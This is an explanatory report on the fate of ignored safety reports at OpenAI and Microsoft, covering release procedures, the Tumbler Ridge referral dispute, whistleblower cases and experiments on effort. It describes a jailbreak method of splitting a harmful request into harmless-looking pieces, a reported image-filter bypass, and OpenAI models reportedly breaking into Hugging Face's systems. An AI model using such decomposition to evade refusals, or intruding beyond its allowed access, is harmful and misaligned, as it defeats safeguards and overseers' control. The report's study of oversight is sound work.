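# What happens to AI safety staff when their reports are not acted on

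## What counts as a safety report that is not acted on?

AI safety staff are employees whose job is to find, assess or reduce the risks from their own company's AI systems. Evaluators measure what a new model can do before its release, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Red team members deliberately attack or misuse their employer's system to find its weak points. Misuse reviewers watch what customers do with a model after release, and alignment researchers study whether a model will do what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. OpenAI (2025) assigns misuse review to its "platform safety" teams, which write the usage rules, monitor use, take action against offenders and pass what they learn back to the safety teams further upstream.

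AI safety staff mostly produce information, such as a test score, a transcript in which the model misbehaved, an alert about a suspicious account or a memo on a flaw in a training method. A finding or concern becomes a report when a staff member passes it to someone with the power to act on it. Many reports change nothing, which may affect their writers' later effort (how much work and care they put in beyond what pay and supervision enforce), candour (how fully and plainly they report what they find next) and retention (whether they stay with the employer).

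### From the tester to the release decision

In an invented case, a red-teamer at a large developer is testing a model two weeks before its release. The model refuses when she asks it outright to help break into a computer network, but when she splits the job into twenty harmless-looking requests across several conversations, it helps with all of them. She sends her team lead a report with the transcripts attached.

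The lead receives many such write-ups and decides which to pass on and in how much detail. The finding can stop there, left in a queue or cut to half a line in a summary. If the lead passes it on, it enters a formal procedure, such as the one OpenAI has published in its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version, staff compile two documents for a release that might carry severe risks. The Capabilities Report gives the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and the Safeguards Report describes the protections against those abilities and the risk that remains. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The red-teamer's finding belongs in the Safeguards Report. A finding that the model was good at political persuasion would belong in neither report, because the framework tracks only biological and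 chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks, and OpenAI deals with persuasion elsewhere.

The advisory group can then declare itself confident in the safeguards and recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones or different conditions of release. Whatever it recommends, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. Even if all of them agree with the red-teamer, an engineering team still has to build the fix alongside its other work.

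To find out what happened to her report, she would have to request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Employees may do this, with limits for highly sensitive material, but a summary of a whole release may well leave out one set of transcripts. OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases.

The procedure is also changing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each step from training to outside release. The conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but the document does not specify which ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team,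 which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

At other developers, the route can be harder to trace. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that the policies were generally unclear about who made the final decision or held a veto. It assessed only the documents, so a company's actual process may be clearer than its published policy.

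### Five outcomes

Suppose the model goes out with the flaw still in it. Any of five things may have happened to the report.

- It went unread. It sat in the queue, or the lead left it out of the summary, and nobody who could have changed the release knew about it.
- Someone read it and did not answer. To the red-teamer this looks exactly like an unread report.
- Someone refused it and gave reasons, for example that an attacker skilled enough to split up the job that way hardly needs the model.
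- Someone accepted it and nobody carried out the fix. There may even be a ticket with an engineer's name on it, and the engineer has since changed teams.
- Someone postponed it, until the next version or until more test results come in.

The effect on the product is the same in all five cases, but the effect on the red-teamer probably differs, for reasons described in research on speaking up at work. That research defines voice as speaking up to someone able to change things, and silence as knowingly withholding a concern or finding. Whether a person chooses voice or silence depends partly on perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something, and partly on psychological safety, the belief that speaking up will not bring punishment. *How employee voice helps community engagement* (Milliken and Tatge, 2016) traces silence to the loss of either belief: employees hold back out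 of fear or because they think their opinion will not matter. In its example, an employee at an IT company raised a concern about some policies and was told to shut up and warned about becoming a troublemaker. The employee dropped the matter for fear of losing the job and went into "a detached mode, making me a yes-man".

A refusal with reasons need not damage psychological safety. It lowers perceived impact, but perhaps only for findings of that sort, since the red-teamer now knows what evidence would have persuaded the people above her. If nobody answers her report, she has to guess whether the lead was busy, her finding was weak, or nobody cares. Accepting a report without fixing the problem raises perceived impact at first, but months later she is disappointed and has grounds to discount the next acceptance as well. A postponed report may still be acted on if the fix is planned for the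 next version, but if three versions have gone by without it, the report has in effect been refused without anyone having to justify the decision.

An unread report differs from the other cases because it may not affect the behaviour of the employee who filed it as long as she believes somebody read it. The company still loses the information.

All of this is reasoning from definitions, and showing that people react in these ways would take measurement. Experiments in which people do work that nobody uses have tested part of it.

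### The managers' case

Suppose forty findings arrive in the two weeks before the release, and each takes an engineer three days to fix and retest. Fixing them all would take 120 engineer-days, but a team of six has only sixty in two weeks, so half of the findings must wait even if all of them are correct.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI handles doubtful alarms after its own models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. When automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have thirty minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. The rule applies to alerts about what powerful models are doing at that moment, and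 would be hard to extend to every memo. For human reports of fast-developing severe risks, the 2025 framework offers a fast track to the advisory group but states no time limit.

Acting on a report also has drawbacks, even when the report is right. OpenAI's stricter security after the break-in caused significant costs and delays to its research, and the company estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Such drawbacks are one reason managers may judge a real flaw too small to fix. OpenAI tells its advisory group to aim for measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm. The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival's model gives the same help with the same break-in, fixing the flaw in one product protects the public less than the red-teamer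 might think.

So a refusal is not necessarily a failure. The red-teamer knows her own finding better than anyone, but she has probably not seen the other thirty-nine findings in the queue. The managers' argument only holds, though, if somebody weighed the report. It can justify a refusal with reasons, or a postponement if someone compared the finding with the rest of the queue. It doesn't excuse leaving a report unopened, and it hardly excuses agreeing to a fix and then forgetting it.

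The people who weigh a safety report usually want the release to go ahead. Other high-risk industries address this with independent checks, but Stelling and colleagues found few of these in the published policies of twelve AI companies. Seven of the companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. A tester at a company without such checks may be unable to tell whether a refusal to act on her report is sound or just convenient, unless it comes with reasons she can check.

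### Exit, voice, loyalty and neglect

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the best-known account of how people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. He described loyalty as an attachment that makes people slower to leave and more willing to complain first.

Psychologists later turned this into a list of four responses to a job that has become unsatisfying. *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) bases the list on Hirschman's book and Rusbult's earlier work on close relationships. Exit is quitting, transferring, looking for another job or thinking about quitting. Voice is any active attempt to improve conditions, from talking to a supervisor to whistleblowing (disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able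 to stop it). Loyalty, now a separate response, is waiting passively but with some optimism for things to get better. Neglect, the new category, is letting things slide through reduced interest or effort, lateness, absence or more errors.

Exit corresponds loosely to retention, because a safety researcher who moves to a product team has made an exit by this definition but still counts as retained in the company's staff figures. Neglect corresponds to a loss of effort, which would be hard to see in a red-teamer because her errors are flaws she did not find. Voice is close to candour but broader, since it includes going to outsiders. A person can also speak up often while leaving out the worst of what they know.

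None of the three corresponds to loyalty. Someone who waits quietly for management to change its mind stays in the job and may work as hard as ever. For a while, a manager could not tell that person from someone who has given up on reporting.

The four responses also differ in whether they are constructive. Rusbult and colleagues judge this by the effect on the relationship between employee and employer, and explicitly not by any wider value. Exit is therefore destructive by definition, even when a resignation alerts the public to a real danger.

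Their theory predicts that people who were satisfied before the trouble began will lean towards voice and loyalty, as will people with a lot invested in the job (years of service, training they could not use elsewhere, friends at work). People with good alternatives should lean towards exit and voice. The results mostly supported these predictions, but the theory also predicted that poor alternatives would make neglect more likely, and they did not. If the pattern holds at AI companies, a safety researcher with other job offers is more likely to argue or leave, and less likely to wait, than a colleague without them.

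### Kinds of evidence

How far these results apply to AI companies depends on the methods used. Rusbult and colleagues used three because each makes up for a weakness in the others. In the first study, 128 psychology students read about an employee whose supervisor had begun to give arbitrary and inconsistent instructions. The researchers wrote eight versions with different job details and randomly assigned sixteen students to each. Random assignment allows a claim about cause, but the students were responding to somebody else's imaginary job. The second study surveyed real employees, but cause was much harder to establish because satisfied people may speak up more, or people who get a hearing may become satisfied. In the third, the researchers put people in an experimental work setting, let conditions decline over time and recorded more of what they did. Surveys can at least show that a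 pattern occurs in more than one workplace. In *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, Rusbult and Lowery found the same links with satisfaction and investment in a 1979 survey of United States federal employees.

Experiments with paid tasks come closest to measuring how an ignored report affects effort. A researcher can pay people for small pieces of work, use or discard the results at random, and count how much work they do afterwards. But the tasks are short and dull, and nobody's sense of vocation depends on them. Any study that records only one response can also mislead. Resignation figures leave out people who stay but stop trying, and counting output doesn't reveal whether someone who still works hard has stopped mentioning bad news. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an encyclopedia article that shares Hirschman's title, concedes that accounting for all four responses at once is "very hard to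 do".

The evidence about AI safety staff themselves consists largely of public statements and case records. A statement by someone who has resigned is good evidence of what that person believed, but weak evidence about colleagues who stayed or who left without speaking publicly, and it seldom includes the managers' reasons. Case records such as internal messages, court filings and incident reports can show who knew what and when. But they mostly come to light because something went wrong, so they include few warnings that managers were right to set aside, and relying on them makes ignoring a report look more dangerous than it is on average.

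Outsiders have little means of correcting that bias. In November 2026 OpenAI brought four research organisations into the company to assess its safety work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for one of the four, Apollo Research. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

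## What happened to particular warnings raised inside AI and software companies?

The public record covers two warnings raised inside OpenAI and two inside Microsoft from the first report to the outcome. At OpenAI, staff argued over whether to tell police about a user who later carried out a mass shooting, and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to the board about weak security. At Microsoft, the engineering manager Shane Jones reported harmful output from an image generator, and the security specialist Andrew Harris reported a flaw in a non-AI login product. Aschenbrenner and Jones both reported problems outside their own jobs, so they were probably more persistent than the average member of safety staff.

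### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios of gun violence to the chatbot over several days. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the usage rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Canada's minister for AI. OpenAI banned the account, but its staff disagreed about whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior management to contact Canadian police, but OpenAI did not.

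On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, before killing herself. A spokesman for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

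OpenAI's rule at the time allowed a referral only where there was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A user who describes shootings but never mentions a place, a weapon or a date might alarm an experienced reviewer and still not count as an imminent risk. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* summarises the province's complaint as saying that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but the leadership declined because the case did not meet a "higher threshold". If so, the reviewers and the leadership may have disagreed about the rule rather than the user. O'Leary says OpenAI found no credible and imminent planning in what it could see in June 2025.

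There are reasons to set a high threshold for reporting users to police. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that OpenAI has said over-enforcement can distress young people and their families and may raise privacy concerns. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and many people who write about violence are writing fiction or describing thoughts they will never act on. With a lower threshold, police would go to some of their homes.

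#### Who made the decision

Published accounts disagree on who decided not to contact the police. The Decoder reports that management decided against a referral. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, cites the same *Wall Street Journal* reporting but says the dozen employees debated the question and decided against it themselves. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that staff debated a call and did not make one, without specifying who made the decision.

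In thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026, people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team judged the threat credible and recommended telling the RCMP, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). They say that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled it. One complaint attributes the decision to Lehane or someone in his chain of command, with approval from chief executive Sam Altman, but makes the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes without knowing it first-hand.

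Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane absolutely false. He told NPR that the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane, and that neither politics nor public relations played any part. In the passages NPR quotes, Kwon does not deny that investigators recommended a referral, and he does not say who decided against one.

British Columbia sued later the same month, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province cites OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. The allegation therefore adds little independent support to the newspaper's report, since both rely on the same people.

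How the episode affected staff depends partly on who made the decision. If the group of twelve settled the matter among themselves, those who wanted to call the police lost an argument with colleagues who had read the same messages, and they might think their view got a fair hearing. If executives overruled the investigators, who were trained to assess threats, the investigators have more reason to think such recommendations are pointless, and perhaps to stop making them.

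#### The apology and the new rules

In April 2026 Altman apologised in a letter to the town's newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

OpenAI had announced new referral rules two months earlier, in O'Leary's letter of 26 February. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. The criteria also allow for a user who may be about to commit an attack but never discusses its target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under these rules if it discovered it today. The company also promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after OpenAI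 banned her first in June 2025, and the company found it only when her name became public.

O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and reported no answer. If they were in force before February, OpenAI had already moved closer to the position of the employees who wanted to call the police, but had still not reported the account that worried them. O'Leary's letter does not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria, and loosening a rule does not help a report the company has already refused unless someone reopens it.

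It is uncertain whether a call to police would have prevented the shooting. The province claims in its lawsuit that one phone call could have, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. But TechCrunch noted that local police already knew Van Rootselaar was unstable, because they had gone to the family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. The chats would have given police new information, but nobody knows how they would have acted on it.

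#### What the courts may bring out

OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits heard in Canada. It argued in September that the witnesses and much of the evidence about what caused the attack are there, where a California court cannot subpoena them (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). By 18 September it had filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the company's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026).

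On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the chat logs made public, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep them sealed, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The company is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about its policies and the shooter's use of its products, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) describes. The logs should help outsiders judge whether the reviewers' alarm was reasonable in June 2025, but outsiders would need the internal review records to learn who refused and what explanation the staff were given.

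Almost nothing is known about how the episode affected the employees who wanted to call the police. Some OpenAI staff spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, which is a form of whistleblowing, but no report records whether the dissenters later flagged fewer accounts, softened their recommendations or resigned. Kwon said the investigators know that one choice at work could stay with them for life, but he was describing his own department in answer to a lawsuit. NPR quoted a former investigator, Tim Marple, who complained that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them. But Marple worked on the team in 2024, before the account came up, so his views are no evidence of how the refusal to call the police affected anyone.

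### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its algorithmic secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

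Most of what is public about the memo comes from Aschenbrenner's June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed the leadership about security. According to Aschenbrenner, the leadership was unhappy that he had gone to the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning for it.

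OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. The stated reason was that he had leaked information by sending three outside researchers a document with ideas about safety and security on the way to artificial general intelligence. He said that he had first checked it for sensitive material and that colleagues often sought outside feedback like this. He also said OpenAI had told him that it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of his security memo.

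OpenAI denies this. A spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that the company appreciated the former employee's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation" (Cade Metz, *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*, 2024). She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security. Metz reported that a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems that hold the models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

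Aschenbrenner says the security incident happened after his memo, but OpenAI says it dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. They may be describing different incidents, or one of them may be wrong. The memo and the written warning would probably settle the question, but neither is public.

After his dismissal, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long series of essays arguing for much tighter security at AI companies, and founded an investment firm. In June 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the US National Security Agency, to its board and to the board's safety and security committee. The appointment is broadly in line with what Aschenbrenner had asked for, but no evidence links it to his memo.

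If his account is right, the memo had some effect, since board members read it and questioned the leadership. A colleague would have learned that going over the leadership's heads is dangerous, more than that reporting is useless. In the terms of research on speaking up, his treatment would lower psychological safety but leave perceived impact unchanged or even raise it. If OpenAI's account is right, a colleague who knew the facts would have learned only not to share internal documents with outsiders. Whether other staff became more guarded after he left is unknown, and because OpenAI fired him, his departure is not evidence of whether he would have stayed.

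### Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones managed software engineers at Microsoft and had no safety role. In late 2023 he began testing image generators in his free time and found what he believed was a way around the safety filters of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image model that Microsoft used in its product Copilot Designer. He reported the problem to Microsoft in early December. Microsoft told him to take it to OpenAI, which he did, but by his account he heard nothing back.

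He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the post, and he did. At the end of January 2024 he described these events in a letter to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state. The technology news site GeekWire reported on the letter. Both companies said publicly that they had investigated and that his technique did not get past their filters. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received his report.

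Both versions could be true. OpenAI may have tested the technique within days, found that it did not work and never told Jones. He would then have had no way to know whether engineers had examined and rejected his report or nobody had opened it. He took the matter to Congress, but a two-line reply explaining the result might have ended it in December, or at least turned it into an argument about test results.

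Meanwhile Jones had found that short, fairly ordinary prompts to Copilot Designer produced disturbing pictures, as Hayden Field of CNBC reported in *Microsoft engineer warns company's AI tool creates violent, sexual images, ignores copyrights* (2024). The prompt "pro-choice" returned demons and monsters with infants, and "car accident" returned sexualised women beside wrecked cars. Jones asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or else to add a warning and change its rating in Google's app store, which listed it as suitable for everyone. According to Jones, the company acknowledged his concerns but kept the product on the market. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board.

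Microsoft told CNBC that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and encouraged staff to use its robust internal channels for investigating them. But Jones said that the Copilot team received more than 1,000 pieces of product feedback a day, and that people had told him in meetings that it had the resources to pursue only the most egregious issues. No team could investigate a thousand messages a day with care, which is a reason to sort them by who sent them. An engineer who has spent weeks testing a product and attaches examples is likely to know more than a customer with a complaint.

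Two days after its first story, CNBC reported that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts Jones had complained about, including "pro-choice". Some other prompts still produced violent images. Microsoft said it was continuously adjusting its filters, and the change may already have been under way. But employees would have seen no change after three months of internal reports, then a partial fix within days of a news story that had apparently prompted it.

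While he waited, Jones kept testing without pay and described his findings to a widening circle of people. He was still a Microsoft employee when he wrote to the regulator. His case is a poor basis for generalising, because someone who tests products in the evening for no reward is unusually motivated to begin with. No public account covers how the episode affected Microsoft's own AI safety testers.

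### Harris and the login flaw

The longest of the four cases comes from ordinary software security. Renee Dudley reconstructed it for ProPublica in *Microsoft Chose Profit Over Security and Left U.S. Government Vulnerable to Russian Hack, Whistleblower Says* (2024), relying on Andrew Harris and former colleagues who supported his account. Microsoft did not dispute the findings.

Harris helped Microsoft's customers deal with break-ins. In 2016, while investigating an attack on a large technology company, he found a weakness in a program that many organisations ran on their own servers. The program confirmed employees' identities to cloud services such as email, so they only had to log in once. An intruder who took over the server could forge these confirmations and use the services as any employee, leaving very little trace.

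Harris reported the weakness to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws the company must fix. The team declined to treat it as a vulnerability because an attacker would first need control of the customer's server, so in its view no "security boundary" had been crossed. Harris disagreed because intruders often take over servers, and the weakness would then give them access to everything the organisation kept in the cloud.

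He then went to the managers responsible for the product. By his account, they agreed that the problem was serious but not that it was urgent. As a stopgap, he proposed telling customers they could protect themselves by switching off the seamless login between office and cloud. The managers objected that a public warning would alert hackers. They also said the change would inconvenience federal employees, who log in with smart cards, at a time when Microsoft was competing for very large government cloud contracts. They preferred to work on a long-term alternative.

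The argument about alerting hackers weakened in November 2017, when the security company CyberArk published a description of the technique. Harris raised the issue again, without success. He also privately warned some customers, including the New York Police Department, which quickly switched the feature off. In August 2020 he left for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security.

Four months later, investigators uncovered the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian state hackers had got into American government agencies and companies through an update to widely used network software. Once inside, they used the weakness Harris had reported to steal data from the cloud. ProPublica found that their targets included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in 2021 that the attackers had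 not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product. His statement was consistent with the Response Center's earlier decision not to list the weakness as a vulnerability.

Microsoft told ProPublica that its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. That defence deserves some weight, because security teams need a rule for separating serious flaws from the rest, and a flaw that only works for someone who already controls a server will often rank low. A red-teamer might be told much the same thing, that anyone skilled enough to exploit her finding hardly needs the model's help. That is sometimes correct, but in Microsoft's case the attackers already had the skill and the access, and the weakness still gave them much more.

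The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board gave some support to Harris's wider complaint in 2024. In a report on a different break-in, by hackers linked to China, it called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The next month the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

As with Jones, there is no sign that Harris tried less after being refused. He pressed the issue for most of four years, but he also took some of his warnings to customers, and he left for a competitor. ProPublica attributes his departure to frustration, which is plausible, although people also change employers for other reasons. Nothing comparable is known about the colleagues who agreed with him and stayed.

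### Why these cases are known

Suppose that in one year the reviewers at an AI company urge managers to call the police about 300 users. The managers decline every time, and one of the 300 goes on to attack someone. Reporters and courts will examine that one refusal in detail, and nobody outside the company will hear of the other 299. A reader who relied on the public record would conclude that the managers' refusals end in disaster, when only one in 300 did. The managers might still have been wrong to decline so often, since preventing one attack may justify many needless police visits. But outsiders can't judge that without knowing about the other 299 cases.

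The Tumbler Ridge dispute became public because people died, and Harris's warning became a national story because Russian hackers used the flaw. Aschenbrenner's memo is known because OpenAI fired him and he talked about it. Jones's warning became public without a disaster, because he wrote to Congress and reporters could test the product themselves.

The record is also skewed towards people who speak up. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a recurring pattern at technology companies. Executives prioritize a safety team for a while, commercial interests take over, the team gradually loses its funding, and some of its more idealistic members talk to a reporter. Staff who instead write shorter reports or keep their next finding to themselves do not talk to reporters, and nobody writes about them. Jones and Harris are known because they persisted, so their cases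 are weak evidence that ignored staff usually persist.

As far as the record shows, none of the four warnings went unread, but an unread report is unlikely to become a public case unless its writer complains. The table compares each warning with five possible outcomes: unread, unanswered, refused with reasons, accepted but not carried out, and postponed.

| Warning | Outcome | Known effect on staff |
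|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge account, OpenAI, 2025 | Refused, because it did not meet the threshold for telling police. Accounts differ on who refused. | Some staff spoke to a newspaper. Nothing is known about effort, later reports or resignations. |
| Aschenbrenner's security memo, OpenAI, 2023 | No clear fit. By his account leaders called it helpful and the board asked questions, but what changed as a result is unknown. | OpenAI fired him and denies that the memo was the reason. Nothing is known about colleagues. |
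| Jones's reports on image generation, Microsoft, 2023–24 | Filter bypass: unanswered by OpenAI, by his account, then rejected in public with a reason. Withdrawal of the product: refused, with some prompts blocked after press coverage. | He kept testing and went to Congress and a regulator. Nothing is known about colleagues. |
| Harris's login flaw, Microsoft, 2016–20 | Refused with reasons by the response team, then postponed by product managers in favour of a long-term alternative. | He kept pressing, warned customers privately and left. Nothing is known about the effort or candour of colleagues who stayed. |

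## Do people work less when their work goes unused?

The public accounts of warnings at OpenAI and Microsoft contain almost nothing about how hard colleagues worked afterwards, but economists have measured effort on simpler tasks. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Man's search for meaning* (2008), Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec paid students to search sheets of letters and to build Lego figures, and varied what happened to the finished work.

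They call work meaningful if it has recognition, purpose or both. Recognition means that another person acknowledges the finished work, with or without praise. Purpose means that the worker can see how the work might serve some goal, even one the worker does not care about.

### Letters and Lego

In the first experiment, 104 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each working alone, searched sheets of random letters for the ten places on each sheet where two s's appeared together. They earned 55 cents for the first sheet, 50 for the second, and five cents less for each sheet after that, until they chose to stop. The pay at which a student stopped gives an estimate of their reservation wage, the least they would accept for doing a bit more work, so a higher reservation wage means the student was less willing to work.

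Ariely and colleagues randomly assigned the students to three conditions and told them in advance what would happen to their sheets. In the acknowledged condition, students wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter examined each one and filed it in a folder. In the ignored condition, the sheets had no names and the experimenter put them on a tall stack without looking at them. In the shredded condition, the experimenter fed each sheet straight into a shredder.

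| Condition | Average sheets completed | Average earnings | Average reservation wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | 9.03 | $3.01 | 14.85¢ |
| Ignored | 6.77 | $2.60 | 26.14¢ |
| Shredded | 6.34 | $2.42 | 28.29¢ |

Students whose sheets went on the stack did a quarter less work on average than students whose sheets went in the folder (p < 0.001). Almost half of the folder group kept working until the pay reached zero. Students whose sheets were shredded completed 0.43 fewer sheets on average than the stack group, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.24).

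A student interested only in money should have handed in more sheets when they were ignored or shredded. Nobody checked those sheets before paying, so the student could have left them half-finished and collected the money faster. Ariely and colleagues later went through the sheets that had not been shredded and found no cheating.

The experiment in the table was too small to establish that ignoring someone's work is as bad as destroying it. A student who completed n sheets earned 57.5n − 2.5n² cents, so each group's average earnings and average output are enough to calculate its standard deviation, a measure of how much students varied. This is about 2.4 sheets in the ignored group and 3.0 in the shredded group. With about 35 students in each, the true effect of shredding work rather than ignoring it could plausibly be anything from a small gain to a further loss of 1.7 sheets.

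In the acknowledged condition, students signed their work, somebody inspected it, and the folder gave them some reason to think somebody might want it later. Any of these could have kept them working, and the inspection could have motivated them either as a sign of interest or simply as supervision. Ariely and colleagues suggest that supervision may raise morale when workers take it as interest in them.

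In the second experiment, 40 male Harvard undergraduates built Lego figures of 40 pieces each. The first figure took about ten minutes to build. The students earned $2.00 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that. For half of the students, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each finished figure apart while the student built the next one, and put the pieces back in the box for reuse. Ariely and colleagues named this condition after Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth who had to push a boulder uphill forever. Students in this condition built 7.2 figures on average, compared with 10.6 for those whose figures piled up (p = 0.005).

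In the experiment by Ariely and colleagues, none of the Lego figures that students built had any use, so those in the Sisyphus condition stopped earlier only because they watched their figures being taken apart. A red-teamer who finds the same flaw in three successive versions of a model is in a somewhat similar position. When the researchers paid other people to guess the result, most guessed the direction correctly, but on average they expected a gap only half as large as the real one. Managers may well underestimate the effect on their staff too.

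Taking the figures apart also weakened the link between speed and output. Among students who kept their figures, faster builders made many more of them, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). In the Sisyphus condition the correlation was 0.25, which is not distinguishable from zero in a group of 20. People speed up with practice, which inflates both correlations, but the difference remained when the researchers measured speed only by the time each student took to build the first figure. Fast builders could earn the most per hour by continuing, but in the Sisyphus condition this no longer seemed to influence when they stopped.

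### Can the 2008 results be trusted?

Journals and other researchers have raised serious doubts about some of Dan Ariely's other work. In September 2026 *Psychological Science* retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines that he had written with Klaus Wertenbroch, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*. Two economists had failed to replicate one of the paper's experiments. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) then reported, in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, what they took to be signs of severe tampering or fabrication in the data. For example, 18 of the 20 participants in one group made exactly the same number of corrections as another participant in each of three proofreading tasks.

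Ariely said he could not answer the questions about the data from his records or memory. Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* points out that the retraction does not establish whether anyone altered the data, or who did.

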